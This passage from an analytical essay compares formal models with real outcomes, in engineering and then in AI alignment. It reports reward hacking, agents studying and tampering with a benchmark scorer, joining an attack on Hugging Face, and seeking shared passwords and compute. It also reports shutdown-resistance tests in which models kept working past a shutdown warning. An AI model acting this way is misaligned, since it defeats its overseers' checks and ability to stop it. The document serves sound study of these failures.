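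x = (γ + ε)/δ and y = (α − ε)/β.

The poison therefore leaves more prey and fewer predators. Later models in which the prey can hide gave the same result. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) reports that Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman also got it from simulations of individual animals, which use a completely different kind of mathematics.

Agreement among models is weak evidence if all of them are wrong about the same thing. Houkes and his co-authors imagine versions of Schelling's segregation model in which residents look further than the next square. Even if a result holds at every distance, it bears on a real city only if one of those versions describes the city well enough. William Wimsatt warned in 1981 of "illusory robustness", in which people wrongly take models to be independent. The stability proofs for adaptive controllers around 1980 look like an example, because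 separate groups relied on the same assumption about the complexity of the controlled machine.

*Buyer beware* (Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, 2011) concludes that robustness analysis helps people discover hypotheses but does not confirm them. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend it as a way to check that a result comes from the mechanism a modeller cares about, and not from assumptions that only simplify the algebra. In 2025, three critics pointed out that a derivation is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real modellers are not perfect reasoners, and that when they find they can do without an assumption, they can reasonably become more confident that the core their models share produces the result. Lehtinen accepts that they still need evidence that the core is true of the world.

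Robustness analysis is therefore most useful for deciding what to check. A result that disappears when the model's assumptions change can be more informative than one that survives. For example, Demirbas's single-step model of the Amazon outage showed no fault, which suggested that the gap between steps was part of the cause.

### Five tests

None of these accounts covers every case, but together with the historical record they suggest five questions to ask about a model's result.

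| Test | Source | A case for it | A case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people find the mechanism in the real system? | Philosophers | The Shuttle's cracked diode produced the kind of signal described in 1982 | Couples did join the American medical match, but it had a stable matching in every year tested |
| Does the result survive weaker assumptions? | Philosophers | Three computers still fail with unlimited rounds of messages | A narrow model with two bidders resembled the Austrian sale, which had six |
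| Does an attacker, bidder or optimizer push towards the bad case? | The cases | Medicare's suppliers had a reason to bid very low | Microsoft knew of no attacks through the flaw in smart-card logins |
| Did an intermediate test agree? | Philosophers and experimenters | Students' auctions ran short before most of Medicare's did | Gripen pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in flight |
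| Does the model give a size as well as a direction? | The cases | Calculations showed that one celebrated effect was too small to explain Europe's auction revenues | Klemperer foresaw the Dutch failure mainly by counting operators and licences |

Looking for the mechanism is the second step in Sugden's reasoning about Schelling. It also guards against relying on a loose resemblance, like the one that led to Cloudflare's outage being called "Byzantine". Some idealizations make the mechanism impossible to see. Koblitz and Menezes judge that proofs that ignore a group's internal structure, as the Bluetooth proof did, have a worse record than proofs that use random oracles.

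Weakening an assumption helps because it leaves one less thing to check in the real system. It helps most when people seriously doubted the assumption. Lehtinen points out that dropping an assumption everybody already thought irrelevant adds almost nothing.

The test about pressure is an inference from the cases, though Koblitz and Menezes come close to it when they observe that cryptographers, unlike people who model nature, face clever and malicious opponents. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, random inputs arriving once per second would trigger the failure about once in 32 years, but an attacker who knows the input can send it today. Koblitz and Menezes also report Brian Snow's remark that a proof helps attackers, because they learn from it which kinds of attack are not worth trying.

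An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for the highest score, could find the bad input without being designed to cause harm. The cases so far offer little evidence about this. The closest is the X-15's controller, which was designed to raise its gain until the loop was nearly unstable.

An intermediate test can reveal omissions that nobody thought to list. Alexandrova and Northcott compare auction designers to racing teams, which know much the same physics, so the winners are those that test more. A team that masters one season's car may still do badly when the regulations change. Northcott makes a similar point about Switzerland's 2000 auction, which failed although the American design had already succeeded. A test is therefore good evidence only if the trial resembles the real system in the ways that affect the outcome.

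The size of an effect matters because other effects may be larger. The strength of a guarantee matters too, because it may be too weak to be useful. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who breaks a protocol could solve a hard problem with 2⁴⁰ times as much work. If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof guarantees only that breaking the protocol takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, which an ordinary computer can manage. Koblitz and Menezes call this a tightness gap and warn that it can make a correct proof meaningless for the key sizes people use. The criterion of size otherwise comes from the cases rather than from these philosophers.

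### Failures and guarantees

In these cases, predictions of failure also seem to transfer to real systems better than guarantees do. There is a logical reason to expect this, since a guarantee has to cover every possible behaviour. Let M be the set of behaviours possible in the model and W the set possible in the real system. To show that the real system can fail, an engineer needs to find only one bad behaviour in M that is also in W. To show that it is safe, the engineer has to prove that M contains no bad behaviour and that every behaviour in W is also in M.

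How well a model's results carry over to a real system depends on whether the model allows too little or too much. Many models leave out things that real systems can do, such as receiving an SSH packet in fragments. A failure found in such a model will often occur in the real system too, but a guarantee may not hold there. Other models allow more than real systems do, and their guarantees carry over better than their failures. The Rackoff–Simon attacker, for example, can get almost anything decrypted, so a scheme that withstands this attacker is safe from weaker ones. But a scheme that fails against it may still be safe where nobody can get messages decrypted.

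Real systems can also have features that prevent the failure a model predicts. For example, time-outs prevent the endless stall that one theorem shows is possible, and politeness kept young doctors at the London Hospital from refusing their posts.

Impossibility theorems need separate treatment because they apply to every possible design for a stated problem. Designers can get around them only by changing the problem. For example, computers can agree despite any number of faulty ones if each message carries a code that only its originator can produce. The X-29 flew because officials waived the stability margin it could not meet, and Polyhedra protected its proof system by keeping circuits too simple to compute the hash. Such changes usually have drawbacks, so the theorem is still useful for working out what a designer would have to give up.

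The historical record is weaker evidence than the logic for the asymmetry between warnings and guarantees. People forget false alarms, which makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Guarantees look less reliable than they are because researchers publish papers about broken ones, while a guarantee that holds usually produces nothing to report. CompCert's verified core and the HACL\* library are exceptions because people tested CompCert for years and kept track of faults in HACL\*. The cases therefore show that someone who relies on a guarantee has more to check, but not that warnings are right more often.

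### Rules fitted to known outcomes

The five tests rest on the same few dozen cases, which are not a random sample. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, about as many as there are cases, so it would be easy to find a pattern that fits these cases but doesn't predict new ones. There is also no good way to weigh the answers when they conflict.

The questions look easier in hindsight than they were. In 1991, someone looking for the attacker's decryption device in a real system would probably have found none and dismissed the warning. The tests also involve applying lessons from some kinds of system to others, so Northcott's doubts about applying economic results from one place to another are relevant here too.

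A fairer trial of these criteria would apply them before the outcome is known. Medicare's next round of contracts is one opportunity. The mechanism and the incentive to bid low both remain in a milder form, but the student experiments tested the old pricing rule, so their results can't be used to estimate the size of the shortage. The criteria therefore support a warning that some suppliers will refuse contracts, with little confidence about how many. If nearly all suppliers sign and deliver, that will be evidence that the criteria give too much weight to the mechanism and the bidders' incentives.

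## Formal models of proxy rewards compared with trained AI systems

Alignment researchers have used formal models to predict what happens when developers train an AI system on an imperfect score. Enough such systems now exist to check some of the predictions. These systems also provide evidence, mostly missing from the engineering cases, about optimizers that find a bad case even though nobody designed them to do harm.

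In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, which scores a measurable substitute. For a programming task, this might be the number of tests the code passes. For conversation, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the system to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

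A system that deletes a failing test can score as well as one that fixes the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Leaving out what is hard to measure

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. The robot keeps improving the attributes it was told about, within the limits of the available resources.

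"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement, so they use their sum as the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, diversity and well-being both start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero.

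| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, because revenue and engagement are scarce and improving them reduces diversity only slightly. After the midpoint, the harm from lost diversity outweighs the benefit of each further gain, but the proxy keeps rising.

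The loss in this example is small because the attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that, under three conditions, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push the total value below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and the robot must keep going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

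The paper also suggests two remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Otherwise, the person can revise the proxy regularly, always including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the table, that means stopping or changing the proxy when all four attributes reach 5. The guarantee for the second remedy assumes that the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and does not interfere with the revisions.

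In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against the smaller ones and used the large one to see what happened to the "true" reward. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by

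d = √D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true reward relative to the start followed

R = d(α − βd).

With reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β are fitted to the data and depend on the size of the reward model. In the first formula, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

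These curves are the kind of intermediate test that the criteria call for, and they agree with the direction of the theorem. They also measure the size of the effect, which the theorem doesn't give, but only in a laboratory setup where a model stands in for people. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were partly explaining known failures, since their paper cites clickbait and polarization as harms from systems that optimize engagement. The paper's mechanism is well supported, but nobody has observed the unlimited loss, and developers can avoid it by stopping the optimization or changing the reward.

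Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. This auditor hacked their first two rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. They switched to a reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model, which was harder to hack. They also added models with no hidden bad behaviour to the training to keep false accusations rare.

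### Rare answers with enormous scores

Developers often reduce a model's reward the further it moves from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. In 2024 Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that whether this penalty protects against a faulty reward model depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

Suppose the only effect of training is that one answer in a thousand is now of a kind that the reward model wrongly scores at a million. This raises the average reward by about 1,000. If the chance of a scoring error of at least t was 1/t² before training, the starting model gave one such answer in a trillion, and the change adds only about 0.02 to D, so the penalty barely increases. If the chance was e⁻ᵗ, such answers were so rare that the same change adds about 1,000 to D, and the penalty can cancel the gain.

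Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed if extreme values are relatively common, and light-tailed if they are very rare. Kwa and his co-authors proved that when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to its starting point, without becoming more useful. They then searched for answers that several existing reward models would score highly, and the errors looked light-tailed.

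The main assumption behind the theorem's warning therefore did not seem to hold for the systems people were using. The paper cautioned that future rewards might be heavy-tailed, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. Light tails alone do not make a proxy safe. The reassuring result for light tails also assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the true quality of an answer, and true reward fell in Gao's experiments anyway. The penalty is a useful defence against one kind of failure, and developers would have to repeat the check for each new reward model.

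### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov asked whether a designer could find a simplified proxy that was completely safe. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

Suppose a cleaning robot can do a thorough job, a quick job or nothing. These are worth 3, 2 and 0 to its owner, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. The proxy puts the options in the right order, but it can still be misleading if the robot may choose at random:

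| Behaviour | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always does the quick job | 1 | 2 |
| Thorough half the time, nothing half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Moving from the first behaviour to the second raises the proxy reward but makes the owner worse off. Skalse and his co-authors proved that when a system can choose among all such random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial, meaning one of the two rewards is constant, or equivalent to the true reward, meaning both rank every behaviour the same way. If the robot has to pick one job and stick to it, the proxy in the example is unhackable. For a finite list of behaviours, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

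Like the other impossibility theorems, this one is hard to escape without changing the problem. But its definition of "hackable" is very broad. It includes the proxy above, even though a robot trained to maximize that proxy would always do the thorough job, which is what its owner wants. The theorem shows that some change in behavior would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but not that training will find one.

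Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a narrower definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimized for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the cleaning robot's proxy is safe, but a self-driving car that scores well on its proxy and drives worse than people do is reward hacking.

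AI systems do learn hacks in training often enough to matter. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found many hacks in its own tests. According to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the models cheated even though they were aware that users would not want them to. In 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that cheating was quite common when its author gave AI systems very difficult tasks and let them work for a long time.

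Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point out that if developers lower the reward whenever a monitor catches a hack, the model may learn hacks that the monitor misses. The monitor in effect becomes part of the proxy reward. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models, this also removed hacks that the monitor had not detected.

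Skalse's theorem did not predict any of these specific hacks, and reward hacking was a familiar problem before 2022. The theorem is most useful as evidence that designers are unlikely to find a simplified reward that needs no monitoring. Laidlaw's definition is more informative about whether a given system will get worse, because people can measure the answer.

### An agent that supplies its own reward

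The oldest of these theorems is in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), where Ring and Orseau considered idealized agents modelled on AIXI, a mathematical agent that can weigh up every computable world it might be in. They gave these agents a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace what it perceives with anything it chooses.

A reinforcement-learning agent of this kind values only the reward signal it receives. *Delusion box* explains that if doing the task gives a reward of 0.7 per step and the box can show a reward of 1 per step forever, the agent uses the box, whatever happens to the world outside. Reward tampering means changing the reward signal or the process that produces it instead of doing the task. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected.

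Bill Hibbard replied that designers could define an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world rather than its inputs. Such an agent would see that the delusion box doesn't change the outside world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

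The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in 2022: trained systems are not generally reward-maximizers at all. Turner argued that reward strengthens the actions and computations that came just before it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter gets better at detecting litter and moving towards it, but it need not develop a goal of getting reward. If it never tries tampering with the reward signal, training never reinforces tampering. If Turner is right, nobody had built the kind of agent to which Ring and Orseau's result applies.

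Some trained systems fit Turner's description. One game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model can also hack its reward by habit, without reasoning about rewards, for instance by marking difficult tests to be skipped. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a simple model in which what a system learns can depend heavily on which strategies it happens to try first.

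Both real examples come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), whose own experiment is some of the best evidence for the opposing view. The experiment tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Asking the model is unreliable, and a model that seeks approval behaves just like an honest one while the grader rewards honesty.

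They therefore made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded a certain programming style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does).

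If the first copy uses the style in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero, so the model was not just becoming more obedient to everyone. The pattern extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept this promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

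The measurement also gave the expected results on models with known habits. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and that version's gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second model, which had learned reward hacking less strongly.

This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that reward never becomes a target, though Turner said only that it does not do so in general. The evidence comes from one run and depends on beliefs that the researchers planted. The measure also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward on the current task is one of several similar aims that training might produce.

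### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, the behavior of a large group of OpenAI's agents looked closer to Ring and Orseau's prediction. The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark, each in its own supposedly isolated environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, examined what the agents did and why.

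According to a summary by Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents most often joined to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Others joined to get answers to particular tasks, or passwords and computing resources to share.

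The agents already had a way to get the answers. They kept going because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. They tried to alter records of what they had done, but the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the source of the transcripts. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) called the incident "exactly what has been predicted". This is partly right, because Ring and Orseau had described 15 years earlier how an agent could work on the signal that measures success instead of on the task, and many of the agents in the incident wrote that they were doing something like that. The optimizer pushed towards the bad case without anyone telling it to, and the incident happened on real computers.

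Other details don't fit the model. Some of these agents deliberately ended their runs to gather information for the rest, and others risked failing their own tasks. Ring and Orseau's agent, which maximizes only its own reward, would have had little reason to do either. These agents were also trying to pass a test, whereas the theorem describes an agent that ignores the outside world and keeps its reward permanently at the maximum.

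The evidence about motives is also limited. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover its safeguards or the extent of the break-in. Højmark and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning often does not match what it finally does. Still, the case is not isolated, since METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

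Ring and Orseau therefore anticipated attempts at reward tampering, though their agent was much simpler and more single-minded than the AI systems that have made such attempts. They also drew a stronger conclusion, that a reward-maximizer will manipulate its own inputs instead of acting on the world, and this has not happened so far. It could happen if training produces systems that fit their assumptions better, and Højmark's results give some reason to take that possibility seriously. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of that study, thinks today's models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and are not plotting towards a lasting goal. But he warns in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that a model with such a goal could behave in just the same way.

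### Training as selection

Turner's objection and Højmark's measurements leave open when training will favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, addresses this question with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any recognizable feature of a model's behaviour, such as reasoning about the grader.

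Training resembles natural selection in that a trait can spread because it goes along with success, whether or not it causes the success. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task. In 20 of them it reasons about the grader, and 12 of those succeed. Of the other 80, 36 succeed. If training simply copied the successful attempts, the share that reason about the grader would rise from 20% to 12/48, or 25%.

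Biologists write this as the Price equation. If z is the trait and w is how strongly training copies an attempt, the change in the trait's average is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + a transmission term.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and success tend to occur together. A bar marks an average. The transmission term covers changes in the trait within the copied attempts. In the example, the transmission term is zero and the first term is 0.024/0.48, or 5 percentage points.

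*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this equation on patterns of activity inside a language model. The experimenters measured the patterns in the model's twelfth layer and trained only the later layers, so a given answer always produced the same pattern and the transmission term was zero. The reward depended only on whether answers were correct. Over 20 training steps, a pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but the size and course of the change varied from pattern to pattern. Ordinary training changes every layer, so the transmission term would normally matter too.

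Van der Weij and his co-authors predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Suppose training can reinforce 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task may be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, a trick specific to one task is reinforced about ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could be reinforced all 1,000 times.

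In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reasoning about reward can similarly come to dominate even when it starts out very rare, if training is varied enough. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, the most important assumption is that learning on one task carries over to the others. If a model learns to think about the grader in programming tasks but not in medical ones, the general habit loses its advantage.

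The Apollo team reports confirming its framework with several models and training methods. These results support the framework, but it can be right even if reward-seeking never becomes dominant, because that outcome also depends on how common reward-seeking is at the start, how often it succeeds and how well it carries over. The rising gap in Højmark's study fits the prediction only loosely, because the study followed one run and did not compare more varied training with less varied training.

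This model is the easiest of these to test against the systems it describes, because developers can measure its quantities and it predicts the size of an effect as well as its direction. It has not yet anticipated a failure. It would do so if a developer used measurements from early in a large training run to publish a forecast of how common reward-seeking would be at the end, and the forecast was right.

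## Formal models of power, shutdown and guaranteed safety compared with AI systems

Reward hacking would matter less if people could always switch off a system that went wrong. Some alignment researchers have used formal models to study whether a capable system would allow itself to be switched off. Others have looked for systems that people could prove safe, or whose claims people could check, before relying on them.

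### Counting reward functions

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into a theorem.

Imagine a robot at a fork. One path switches it off for good. The other leads to a hall with two doors, and the robot stays forever in whichever room it enters. A reward function gives each final state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing at every point. The best policy, which theorists call optimal, collects the most reward. If the future is long enough, only the final state matters. Suppose the three final states are worth 0, 5 and 10 in some order:

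| Off | Kitchen | Garage | Best choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Hall |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Hall |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Hall |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Hall |

"Most reward functions" refers to this kind of count. If switching off is best under some reward function, swapping its reward with a room's gives another function under which the hall is best. So switching off can never be best in more of the rearrangements than the hall is. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, switching off would be best in only 1% of the rearrangements.

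Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V\*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent can collect from there, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The average is over possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the hall has 2/3, and a hall with 99 doors has 0.99.

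The theorem also covers much larger worlds if the options after one choice include a copy of the options after the other. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

The proof assumes an agent with an optimal policy in a finite world that it can see completely. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to generalize, and suggested that such agents would usually stop people from deactivating them if they could. But they constructed a world in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, and they noted that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random.

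By 2024 Turner had come to think the theorem was a poor guide to trained systems, and regretted spending thousands of hours on such proofs. One reason was the objection described in the last section, that a trained system need not aim at its reward. The other was that counting possibilities does not show which one training will produce. In Turner's example, almost every function that gets 992 particular four-digit additions right will get nearly all others wrong, but a network trained on 992 such sums still learned to add.

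Turner still thinks the results are informative about agents that choose actions for their outcomes. A 2022 sequel with Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement for an optimal policy. It needs only a decision procedure that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, regardless of how that function treats new situations. Thorstad replies that a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful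 for most goals, but doubts that the claim will predict much, partly because it isn't always possible to say which of an agent's options gives it more power.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a design for a robot that would not disable its off switch. The robot tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or press the switch.

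Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth 20p − 10 on average. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, proposing the action is worth 10p − 10e.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts immediately | Asks a person who is never wrong | Asks a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
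|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by asking a person before acting than by deciding alone, provided the person always chooses correctly. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A confident robot has less reason to ask a fallible person. If it is 95% confident, it gains by asking only if the person is wrong less than 5% of the time. They accept this result for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

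Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the robot's confidence is misplaced. (CIRL is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever θ is, and ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These cases lower the person's expected payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

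Carey says a wrong prior, meaning faulty starting beliefs, can cause the same problem. The table above shows how. Suppose the action is good only 60% of the time, but the robot starts out certain that it is good, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. The robot acts without asking because it expects a payoff of 10 from acting and 9 from asking. The person gets 2 on average, but would have got 5 if the robot had started with correct beliefs and asked.

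A built-in rule to obey shutdown orders fixes Carey's original example. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the rule fails if the robot can avoid the situations where the button works. Carey argued for shutdown mechanisms that rely on less being correct, such as only one small verified module, because the button is meant for cases where other precautions have failed.

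Another approach is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run, which Carissa Cullen and colleagues have done in simple grid games. Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. When a short game offers one coin and a longer one offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the 100, while an indifferent one picks each length half the time and averages about 50.

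### The shutdown tests of 2025

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test resembling the off-switch game on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to continue 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad reviews the published results.

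An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction also gave shutdown priority over everything else.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers blamed unclear instructions. They ran a similar test on their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version. They were stricter than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model used the command as its very next step.

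| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and it should keep using the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its work, and often also about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind's team did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and did not claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

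Palisade's researchers largely agree about the cause and say they never claimed the models had a general drive to survive. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what instrumental convergence means. A reply distinguished this from a general habit of self-preservation, for which the test gave no evidence.

The commenter is right that Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on a survival instinct. But the tests have little bearing on Turner's theorem, because the researchers set one task and did not vary the reward. The tests don't confirm the off-switch game either. A model might comply because it treats a clear order as evidence of what people want, as the game's robot does, or because its developers trained it to follow orders.

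Thorstad adds that continuing would have done no significant harm in Palisade's test. An urgent request to stop would suggest that continuing might be disastrous, which would give an agent more reason to comply, but only if it cared about people's wishes.

### Power-seeking in 2026

A later test, *SysAdmin* (2026) from Propensity Labs, looked for power-seeking more broadly. It put leading models in charge of a realistic Linux system and checked for behaviour such as acquiring unneeded resources or hiding their actions. After correction for judging errors, each model's rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. The method detected every case in which researchers had told models to seek power, so it probably missed little. Specification gaming and resistance to goal changes were more pronounced. Resistance to goal changes overlaps with power-seeking, since Omohundro's 2008 argument also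 covered keeping one's goals unchanged.

Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation comes from Turner's theorem, which is about an agent's own options.

*SysAdmin* counts actions, but *Instrumental Choices* (2026) cautions that an apparently power-seeking action may result from ambiguous instructions or learned associations. Tests that score only a model's written answers have a similar weakness. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out that such answers don't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

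The clearest case outside a planned test is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents sought passwords and computing resources to share. They were gathering resources as a means to something else, as Omohundro had described, but one incident doesn't show how common this is.

### Debates that an honest system can lose

An off switch is little use to people who can't tell that a system is misleading them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge.

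Suppose one debater falsely claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a million, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The honest debater asks for the totals of the first and second halves. The judge checks that these add up to a million. Since the real total is different, at least one of them must be false. The honest debater picks a false one and asks for the totals of its two halves. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge looks up.

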